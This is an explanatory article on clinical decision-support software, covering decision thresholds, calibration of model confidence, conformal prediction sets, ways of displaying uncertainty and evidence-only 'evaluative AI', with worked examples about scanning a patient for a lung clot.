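# Decision-support systems that organise information and show uncertainty while people decide

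## What a decision-support system does and where judgment enters

A decision-support system is software that informs a decision a person has to make. Hospitals use these systems to estimate a patient's risk of disease, banks use them to assess loan applicants, and airlines have used them to assign aircraft to gates. Some only collect and arrange information, while others also produce a verdict, which is the system's own answer to the question being decided, such as a diagnosis or a recommended action. In both cases, the decision formally stays with the person. Researchers disagree about how much of the work the software should take over and how it should show uncertainty.

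### One decision in four stages

A woman comes to an emergency department short of breath and with sharp chest pain. The doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. A missed clot can kill her. But the scan exposes her to radiation and to a contrast dye that can harm the kidneys, and most people with these symptoms have something else.

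Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Applied to the scan, they look like this:

| Stage | What the doctor has to do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Take the history, examine the patient, find old records | Pull earlier scans, prescriptions and blood results from several databases and put those that bear on clots at the top |
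| Analyse it | Judge how likely a clot is | Turn the findings into a probability, or list what speaks for and against a clot |
| Choose an action | Decide to scan, to test further or to look for another cause | Rank the options or recommend one |
| Carry it out | Order the scan | Place the order, book the scanner, alert the radiographer |

This kind of analysis does not require artificial intelligence. Doctors have long used the Wells score, which estimates the probability of a clot from clinical signs and symptoms before any imaging (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018).

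The machine can do a little or a lot of the work at each stage. At the choosing stage, a program might list every option, recommend a single one, or order the scan unless the doctor objects within a minute. The degree of automation depends on both how many stages the machine covers and how much it does in each. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The harm from machine errors tends to grow once automation moves from analysing to choosing. It is easy to make that move by accident, because a label that looks like analysis can already contain a choice.

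### Probabilities and stakes

Suppose the software puts the patient's probability of a clot at 8%. Whether 8% justifies a scan depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let an unneeded scan count as 1 unit of harm, a missed clot as 19 and a correct choice as zero. (The numbers are illustrative, and the sum assumes that the scan finds every clot.) If the probability of a clot is *p*, scanning has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − *p*), since the scan is unneeded only when there is no clot. Not scanning has an expected harm of 19 × *p*. Scanning is therefore the better choice when

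19*p* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + 19) = 5%.

This 5% is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given how bad each kind of error is. The patient's probability of a clot is 8%, so she should have her scan. Among 100 patients like her, about 8 have a clot, so scanning nobody causes 8 × 19 = 152 units of harm, while scanning everybody causes 92, one for each unnecessary scan.

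Now suppose the hospital's tool prints "low risk" for every patient below 10%, and the doctor reads the label and sends the patient home. A threshold of 10% is correct only if a missed clot is 9 times as bad as an unneeded scan, because 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. At that weight, scanning nobody in the group of 100 does 72 units of harm, while scanning everyone does the same 92 as before, so sending the patient home is right. The tool's probability may be accurate in both cases, but the label depends on a different weighing of harms, which the doctor had no way to see.

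Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, applied this reasoning to tests that carry risks and sometimes give the wrong answer. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment; above the upper one, the doctor treats without further testing; between them, the doctor tests and acts on the result. For the simpler choice between treating and not treating, Djulbegovic and colleagues give the classic threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If *B* is 19 and *H* is 1, the threshold is again 5%.

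Few doctors think in units of harm, but they can work out the ratio more naturally from how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

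Developers of published tools often set cut-offs ad hoc, according to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, and the relative harm that a cut-off implies for each kind of error may make no clinical sense. A developer who picks the cut-off that classifies the most patients correctly treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. With a well-calibrated model, that amounts to a threshold of 50%, so a doctor who used it to decide whom to scan for clots would scan only patients who were more likely than not to have one.

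Some published models do use a 10% cut-off. *Development of an emergency department triage tool to predict admission or discharge* describes a model that labels older patients "low risk" of hospital admission when their predicted probability is under 10%. Its developers chose the cut-off from measures of the model's performance, to balance the two kinds of error, and then also tried 20%. A patient at 15% is "moderate risk" with the 10% cut-off and "low risk" with the 20% one. *Prediction of Surgical Intervention in Acute Knee Trauma* also sets its "low" group below 10%, for an outcome with quite different stakes, although it presents its thresholds as exploratory. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does better by explaining that a 5% threshold weights a missed cancer about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral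 for expert review or tissue sampling, and a 30% threshold about 2.3 times as heavily.

The threshold also depends on whose weighing of the harms is used. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula that represents how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If the woman in the emergency department minds an unneeded scan twice as much as the doctor assumed, her threshold rises to 2/(2 + 19), or about 9.5%. She can then reasonably decline the scan at a risk of 8%, though another patient with the same risk can reasonably insist on it. No fixed label suits both patients, which is one reason *Three myths* favours a continuous risk estimate over risk groups when doctor and patient decide together.

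### Calibration, and doubt that more information cannot remove

All of this assumes that the 8% is about right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and about 8 in 100 of the patients it gives an 8% risk have a clot. A system can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If it halved every risk, the patients would stay in the same order, but the woman's risk would appear as 4%, below the 5% threshold.

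*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical-care patients. Its predictions agreed acceptably with outcomes, though they were somewhat too high for the patients at greatest risk. At the cut-off in use, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. A doctor who took "high risk" to mean "will probably die" would have been wrong about most of them, and the paper rules out using the cut-off to trigger limits on treatment.

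Even when a system is well calibrated over many patients, the doctor is still unsure about this one. More information would reduce part of that doubt. For example, a negative result on a blood test might divide the odds of a clot by ten. For a patient at 8%, that would bring the probability to just under 1%, well below the threshold, so the test is worth doing before the scan. For a patient at 40%, the same result would leave about 6%. She needs the scan whatever the blood test shows, so the test would only delay it. Some reducible doubt also comes from the model itself. If the developers had data on few pregnant women, its estimate for a pregnant patient is unreliable, and more data would improve it, but not in time for this decision.

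Some uncertainty remains however much information anyone collects beforehand. If the scan finds a clot and the doctor prescribes a blood thinner, nobody can say in advance whether this patient will bleed. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue more generally that a treatment's harms and benefits to an individual lie in the future, so the doctor has to decide using data from groups. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, and they call the kind that more information can reduce epistemic. The doctor has reason to look further if the uncertainty is epistemic and to decide now if it is aleatory, but she can't tell which kind she faces from a single percentage on a screen.

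### Mental effort and reliance

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory and attention, which are both limited. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) describes how people cope by breaking a task into steps, combining many details into one concept such as "pneumonia", and putting their thoughts on paper to extend their mental workspace. Software can help in the same way by grouping forty findings under three headings. It can also add to the load, for instance by attaching a complicated explanation to every estimate.

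Researchers measure load in several ways:

- **Questionnaires.** The commonest is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the American space agency developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the original version they also compare these six items in pairs to show which mattered most, and the comparisons supply the weights for an overall score.
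- **Time.** A stopwatch is cheap and objective, but a quick decision may be an easy one or a careless one.
- **Secondary tasks.** While working on the main problem, the person also has to respond to something simple, such as a tone. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main problem leaves little capacity to spare. The extra task can itself disturb the work.

None of the three is a measure of decision quality. A doctor who accepts a recommendation after four seconds will report a low load even if the recommendation was wrong.

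Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. For example, the doctor would have scanned the woman if she had had no tool, but the tool printed "low risk" and the doctor sent her home with a clot. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right. Counting how often doctors agree with a tool cannot separate these errors from good use, because doctors should follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

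Complementarity means that person and machine together beat the better of the two working alone. If the doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100, the tool in 86 and the two together in 84, the tool has helped the doctor, but the pair falls short of complementarity because the tool alone would have been right more often. Counting correct answers can mislead, however, when some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 16 of the pair's errors are unneeded scans, while the tool's 14 errors are 12 unneeded scans and two missed clots. With the weights from before (1 for an unneeded scan and 19 for a missed clot), the pair does 16 units of harm and the tool alone does 12 + 38 = 50.

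### Where the idea came from

The hope that computers might prepare decisions for people predates most of the software for doing it. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep track of how he spent his working hours, and he reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but each experimenter had defined the measure of noise differently. He spent hours making the figures comparable, after which he needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Licklider admitted that one man's notes on himself were slim evidence, but he saw in them a case for a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines did the routine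 work in between.

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a research programme to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His best-known illustration is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside from any angle, keeps the lists of specifications, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. This would now be called evidence-only support, which shows sources, findings or arguments but gives no verdict.

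Licklider and Engelbart differed less sharply than *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) suggests. The paper treats them as founders of rival traditions, with the computer as a colleague for Licklider and a tool for Engelbart. Licklider did compare the interaction he hoped for to thinking with a colleague, and he expected computers to do some diagnosis and to evaluate courses of action, but he gave them a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis. He also thought the partnership would be temporary. He expected machines to outdo the human brain in most things eventually, though he thought that might take 10 years or 500.

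Decision-support systems became a research field in the mid-1970s, growing out of studies of how organisations decide. A typical system combined a database with a statistical or financial model and let managers test assumptions on a screen. Designers soon distinguished passive systems, which inform but make no suggestions, from active ones, which propose a solution. The active form is common in current AI systems. The user poses a problem and the system returns a recommendation with an explanation, a pattern Koon calls "recommend and defend".

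There are four competing views on the role a decision-support system should play. The first is that the system should give a recommendation and state its confidence, so that the person knows when to rely on it. The second is that it should provide evidence and alternatives but no recommendation, leaving the person to reach the conclusion. The third, called routing, is that either the machine or a person should decide each case, depending on which is expected to do better. The fourth is that a person's final say counts only if certain conditions are met, including that the person has the time, information and authority to overrule the machine.

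## The case for a recommendation with a stated confidence

People who favour a recommendation with a stated confidence think withholding a good answer wastes information. They want the confidence included so that a doctor can move on to the next patient after reading "no clot, 99%" but knows to look harder after reading "no clot, 70%".

### What a calibrated probability is worth

In the previous section's example, 8 of 100 patients had a clot. The doctor couldn't tell the patients apart, so her best choice was to scan them all. That caused 92 units of harm, counting 1 for each unneeded scan and 19 for each missed clot. Suppose she now has a calibrated model that puts 60 of the patients at 2% risk and the other 40 at 17%. Only the 40 are above her decision threshold of 5%, so she scans them and sends the rest home. About 33 of the scans are unneeded, and the 1.2 clots she can expect to miss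 add 23 units. The total is 56 units of harm, 36 fewer than when she scanned everyone.

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the value of information as the drop in expected loss when an ideally rational person receives it. This value is never negative, because such a person can ignore information that doesn't help.

A probability also leaves the doctor to weigh the harms. With the same model, a colleague whose threshold is 1% would scan all 100 patients, and one whose threshold is 20% would scan none. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) restate the known result that, for anyone who wants the best outcome on average, no rule for acting on calibrated forecasts beats treating each forecast as correct. If the hospital also wants a recommendation on the screen, the software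 can print the threshold beside it, as in "8%, scan advised above 5%".

The case for a recommendation with a stated confidence is strongest when the doctor knows nothing about the patient that the model lacks, which is also when there is least reason for a person to decide. Hullman and colleagues cite many studies in which statistical models, on average, outperformed people who had no extra information. They also point out that full automation should give the best decisions in such settings, and that the person may be there only for reasons such as liability.

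### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. It computes a raw score for each answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that, like probabilities, add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. The formula does not ensure that answers given 67% are right 67% of the time.

Developers therefore recalibrate the model on cases with known answers that they held out of training. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number, chosen so that the probabilities fit these cases. Dividing the scores above by 1.5 gives probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%. The answers stay in the same order, but the probability of the first choice falls. Platt scaling also recalibrates the model, by fitting an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities.

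Language models are harder, because the answer can be any piece of text. Researchers get a confidence from them in three main ways.

The first method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This measures how likely the wording is, which is not quite how likely the answer is to be true. A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence.

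Another way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this with a prompt that contains the question and the model's full response and requests a number from 0 to 100. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the number is itself generated text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may reflect training patterns, the phrasing of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning.

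The last way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 80%. Each extra sample takes more time and money, and a model with a systematic error will give the same wrong answer every time, which this method reports as 100% confidence.

None of the three is reliably best. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods on three sets of medical cases. Some of the methods that ask the model did well on two of the sets but much worse than the others on the third. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a closed commercial model can't use them.

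Ren and colleagues also argue that confidence should depend on how much information the model has. Their example is a chatbot that diagnoses appendicitis from three symptoms with a confidence of 98, then is given the further symptom of diarrhoea and changes its diagnosis to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. Their method looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient's account supports, contradicts or leaves out. It beat the other 27 methods at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. That is useful for deciding when to investigate further, but it doesn't show that diagnoses given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

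How researchers measure token probabilities also matters. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence was better calibrated. They tested mostly small open models, though the shift also appeared in four larger ones.

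Studies disagree about whether longer reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes better calibration to exploring alternatives and backtracking before answering, whereas *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* concludes that larger reasoning budgets make models overconfident. The findings may be compatible, since the first paper studied models trained to reason and the second set reasoning budgets through the prompt.

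### Checking the figures

To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives these figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in a test with buried evidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap in points |
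|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79 | 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 |
| 80–89 | 3 | 86% | 33% | 53 |
| 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17 |

The first two bins hold too few answers to mean much. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is about 19 points. Almost all of it comes from the top bin, where the model was about 98% confident and right about 81% of the time.

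The average understates the problem for someone deciding which answers to check. The model got 26 of these 123 answers wrong. A person who double-checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would check five, catch four errors and miss the other 22. Recalibration could lower the 98% to a more accurate 81%, but it would not show which of the other 118 answers were wrong.

Good calibration is not enough to make a tool useful. If 8 in 100 emergency patients had a clot, a tool that gave every patient an 8% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to scan. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

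Other models and tasks give quite different results. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error ranged from about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the human tester did better than any model. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's stated confidence at its highest level was less than one point from its accuracy, but most models were badly overconfident.

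Extra training can reduce the error in a model's stated confidence, though by a smaller proportion on unfamiliar material. In one comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training cut the error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on others. A hospital that wants to rely on a stated confidence has to check it on its own cases.

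### A list of answers with a guarantee

Checking one probability is manageable, but a diagnosis can have hundreds of possible answers. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate all the probabilities at once grows exponentially with the number of answers. Split conformal prediction, which needs less data, produces a prediction set, a list of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate.

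Suppose a hospital wants the list to contain the true diagnosis in 90% of cases, and it has records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.

1. The software runs the model on each of the 99 and scores the case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
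2. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, counting from the smallest. Say this is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient a probability of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure, 0.15 for a clot and 0.05 for a cracked rib, the set contains the first three. A patient with 0.90 for pneumonia would get a set containing only pneumonia. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the length of the list signals uncertainty. In their randomised trial, people were more accurate with such sets than with lists of a fixed length.

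The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score, which nobody knows yet, among the other 99. If the new patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the cut-off and the true diagnosis is on the list. With a poor model the guarantee still holds, but the lists are long.

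It requires the new patients to resemble the old ones, so that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. A new scanner or a flu epidemic can break this requirement, and so can doubt about the diagnoses themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the standard method may miss its target when the true label is ambiguous.

Even when the conditions hold, the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients are straightforward and the list contains the truth for 95% of them, while the other 20 have several illnesses and the list contains it for only 70%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A doctor who trusts that figure when treating one of the complicated patients overestimates the list's reliability by 20 points. Hullman and colleagues report that applied papers sometimes make this mistake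 and call the sets "personalized". No method can guarantee the rate for each patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Guarantees for named groups, such as patients over 80, are possible but need more data.

The average also depends on which 99 patients the hospital happened to use. A different 99 would give a slightly different cut-off, and with so few cases the true long-run rate can easily be 87% or 93%.

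### What to do with a prediction set

A doctor with a calibrated probability can decide by comparing it with her threshold for acting. Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, comes with no such rule because it doesn't show which answers are more likely.

Suppose the doctor has the list of pneumonia, heart failure and clot, and must decide whether to start a blood thinner before the scan. She considers an untreated clot 4 times as bad as an unneeded dose, so her threshold for treating is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. If she treats the three diagnoses as equally likely, the chance of a clot is about 33% and she starts the drug. If she relies on her experience that 45% of her patients have pneumonia, 25% heart failure and 5% a clot, she might scale these figures to fit the 90% and get 0.05/0.75 × 0.9 = 6%, so she waits. If she wants to avoid the worst case,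 she starts the drug, because an untreated clot is worse than an unneeded dose. Each approach is a reasonable reading of the same list. If she had also seen the model's own figure of 15% for a clot, and it was calibrated, she would have known to wait because it is below her threshold.

The problem exists even when the doctor has only the model's information, and extra knowledge makes it worse. If she notices a swollen calf, which the model has no field for, the 90% no longer applies to patients with this list and a swollen calf. The 15% no longer applies either, and Hullman and colleagues stress that a doctor can make worse decisions by trusting a calibrated probability over what she can see. But she can adjust the 15%, whereas a bare list gives her no number to adjust. If a swollen calf is three times as common in patients with a clot as in those without, and the model's other findings don't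 already reflect the calf, the odds go from 15:85 to 45:85, or about 35%, and she starts the drug.

Kiyani and colleagues had already defended prediction sets, in work the critique discusses. They argue that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result, while prediction sets suit people who want a guarantee that the outcome will reach a certain level in at least 90% of cases. They prove that people who want this guarantee should choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. They also show how to build the sets around the stakes of the decision, which the simple recipe above leaves out. Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may be reasonable in medicine.

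The rule has a blind spot, however, because it ignores everything outside the set. If the list contains only pneumonia and heart failure, the worst result of not scanning is zero harm, so the rule sends the patient home. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct for this when the aim is to limit expected loss. The loss they assign to an action is

worst loss inside the set + *α* × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

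where *α* is the allowed miss rate, here 10%, and the second term counts only if it is positive. Not scanning now scores 0 + 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and scanning scores 1, so the doctor scans. The derivation assumes that the 90% holds for every kind of patient, which is rarely achievable, but the method still reduced critical mistakes in tests with the ordinary average guarantee.

The correction makes sets safer but doesn't recover the information they discard. If the model gave a calibrated 3% probability of a clot, the patient would be below the 5% threshold and would not need the scan. The set shows only that a clot is not on the list, so the rule has to allow for a risk of up to 10%. A calibrated probability works better for a yes-or-no decision with a known threshold. Sets are more useful when there are too many possible answers to calibrate each one, or when the doctor mainly needs a reminder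 of what to rule out.

Another reply is to use the doctor's extra knowledge directly, as *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The doctor first writes her own list of diagnoses. The software then applies one cut-off for removing diagnoses from her list and another for adding ones she left out. For example, it might keep any of her diagnoses above 3% but add a new one only above 30%. The hospital chooses how often the software may drop the true diagnosis when she listed it, and how often it may fail to add it when she didn't. Her observation of the calf can affect the result through her list, even though the software has no record of it.

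The guarantees again assume that future cases resemble past ones, but doctors may change the lists they write as they get used to the software. Noorani and colleagues therefore add a version that adjusts the cut-offs after every case, and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to several rounds of exchange. The result is still a list, so the doctor has to decide how to act on it.

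### Choosing a display

The same estimate can appear on the screen in several forms. For a patient with a 15% risk of a clot, the main options are:

| Format | On the screen | Can the doctor compare it with her threshold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Clot: 15%" | Yes | Doesn't show which patients the 15% describes |
| Frequency | "15 of 100 patients like this one have a clot" | Yes | Takes up space when there are many possible answers |
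| Range | "Clot: 8% to 25%" | Only if the whole range is on one side of it | Readers have to know what the range covers |
| Words | "Clot unlikely" | No | Readers attach different numbers to the same word |
| Colour | An amber light | No | The developer's cut-off sets the colour |
| Prediction set | "Pneumonia, heart failure, clot" | No | Doesn't show which answer is likeliest |

A percentage and a frequency can express the same estimate, but the frequency makes it clear that the estimate comes from a group. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin-cancer screening study in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the system.

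Two kinds of range are easy to confuse. A range around a quantity, such as "6 to 9 nurses needed on Tuesday", shows how much the outcome may vary. A range around a probability shows how uncertain the model's estimate is. If the doctor must act now and wants the best average result, the second kind adds nothing to a well-chosen single figure. If she can wait for a blood test, a wide range that straddles her threshold is a good reason to wait. Readers can struggle even with the first kind. The 16 hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study often misread shaded 95% ranges around staffing forecasts.

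People take in words and colours quickly, so they work well for directing attention, for example to the three patients out of forty whom the doctor should see first. Like the "low risk" label, they are a poor basis for the decision itself.

Designers can also combine formats. A screen might list three diagnoses with a recalibrated probability beside each, which would remind the doctor of the alternatives and give her a number to compare with her threshold. The screen would have to make clear that the 90% is how often such lists contain the true diagnosis, while the 15% is the estimated probability of a clot.

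## The case for evidence and alternatives without a verdict

A stated confidence helps a doctor who treats the machine's answer as one more piece of information. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that people often don't treat it that way, and that for many important decisions the system should withhold its answer. He compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, goes through the evidence for and against it, and rarely offers an opinion. Miller wants decision-support systems to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

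### Why an answer can get in the way

A doctor who suspects a clot may use a "recommend and defend" system that shows "pneumonia, 70%" with its reasons. She can accept or reject that diagnosis, but the system gives her little help in working out whether she was right about the clot. Miller argues that this can lead some people to accept an answer simply because it came from a machine, and others to reject it for the same reason. Either way, they fix on one hypothesis and stop examining the rest.

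Developers hoped that explanations would solve the problem by letting users check the machine's reasoning. Miller cites experiments in which most people paid little attention to the explanations, and some of those who did became overconfident. He also objects that a typical explanation gives only the case for the recommended answer and the case against its rivals. The doctor learns why pneumonia is more likely than a clot, but not the evidence for a clot or against pneumonia.

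The rest of Miller's argument concerns how people reach decisions. A doctor who sees puzzling symptoms thinks of a few possible causes, looks for evidence for or against each one, and settles on the cause that fits best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. A recommendation interrupts this process by making her work out why the machine gave it. Miller also draws on a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. A tool built on this finding would let the doctor start from her hunch and make the evidence against it easy to find.

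Miller acknowledges that the experiments he cites in which people ignored explanations mostly used members of the public and low-stakes tasks, and that experts with more to lose may behave differently.

### Evaluative AI step by step

For a patient with chest pain, the process would go roughly like this:

1. **Filter the options.** The software removes unlikely causes and leaves, say, pneumonia, heart failure and a clot. It may hide their probabilities, so that the doctor doesn't fix on the likeliest. A prediction set could do this job.
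2. **Let the doctor choose a hypothesis.** She picks the clot, because the pain came on suddenly.
3. **Show the evidence on both sides.** The screen lists the findings that support a clot and the ones that count against it.
4. **Compare it with rivals.** She can ask for the same two lists for pneumonia, or for a direct comparison of any two causes, including ones that the model considers unlikely.
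5. **Decide and keep a record.** She notes her decision, the evidence for and against it, and why she rejected the alternatives. The record includes anything she knew that the software didn't.

Miller's own sketch is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, location on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it.

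*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working tool of this kind. The user uploads an image, picks one of the seven diagnoses and sees how strongly each visual feature counts for or against it, next to five training images with the same feature. One version gives the features names such as "regular pigmentation", while the other only numbers them, so the user has to work out from the images what "Feature 1" is. On 140 test images, the underlying models were about as accurate as the standard image classifiers they started from, but the paper includes no test with doctors.

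Miller thinks the approach suits medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough for the person accountable for them to explore the options. He accepts that a recommendation may be better when the stakes are low, time is short or an organisation has to make decisions at scale.

### How much each finding counts

To list evidence for and against a clot, the software must work out which side each finding supports and how strongly. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure from information theory for this, and *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used it to put evaluative AI into practice.

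The measure follows from Bayes' rule. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the patient has a clot, and *x* a finding. Then

P(*h* given *x*) = P(*x* given *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*x*).

The same rule gives the probability that she has no clot, with "not *h*" in place of *h*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(*x*) and leaves

odds after the finding = odds before × P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*).

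The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the finding is in patients with and without a clot. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding makes no difference. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a screen can show the weights as bars to the left and right of a line, and the reader can add them up.

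Suppose a patient's odds of a clot are 1 to 9. She had an operation two weeks ago, which is true of 30% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without. Her heart rate is normal, which is true of 40% of patients with a clot and 80% of those without. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence (base-10 logarithm) | Odds of a clot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
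| Starting point | – | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Recent operation | 3 | +0.477 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Normal heart rate | 0.5 | −0.301 | 1 to 6 | 14% |

The starting odds have a logarithm of −0.954. Adding the two weights gives −0.778, which is the logarithm of 1/6.

The breakdown is most useful when the doctor has information the model didn't use, such as the swollen calf in the previous section. If she saw only "14%", she wouldn't know whether the model had already counted the calf or whether she should adjust for it, but the list of findings shows her that it wasn't counted.

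The doctor can also discount a finding. Le and colleagues multiply each weight by an importance factor that the user sets. In their example, a clinician ignores dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. If the patient with the suspected clot takes a drug that slows the heart, her normal heart rate is weak evidence against a clot. Setting its weight to zero returns the probability to 25%. A doctor whose threshold for starting a blood thinner before the scan is 20% would then start it, but would have waited at 14%.

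Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent, both among patients with a clot and among patients without one. Le and colleagues' implementation relies on this assumption, which is often false for medical findings. Suppose the record also shows that the patient spent a week in bed, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. Leaving the heart rate aside, the operation and the week in bed would together raise the odds of a clot from 1:9 to 9:9, or a probability of 50%. But if everyone who had an operation spent a week in bed, and nobody else did, the software has counted the same fact twice and the correct probability is still 25%. The correct multiplier for the week in bed is its likelihood ratio among patients who had an operation, which here is 1.

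The assumption can also fail less visibly when there are more than two possible diagnoses. For example, "no clot" covers both pneumonia and cracked ribs. Fever and cough might be unrelated within each of these groups of patients but still tend to occur together when the groups are combined, because most of the people with either symptom have pneumonia. Adding the separate weights for fever and cough then misstates how strongly the pair counts against a clot.

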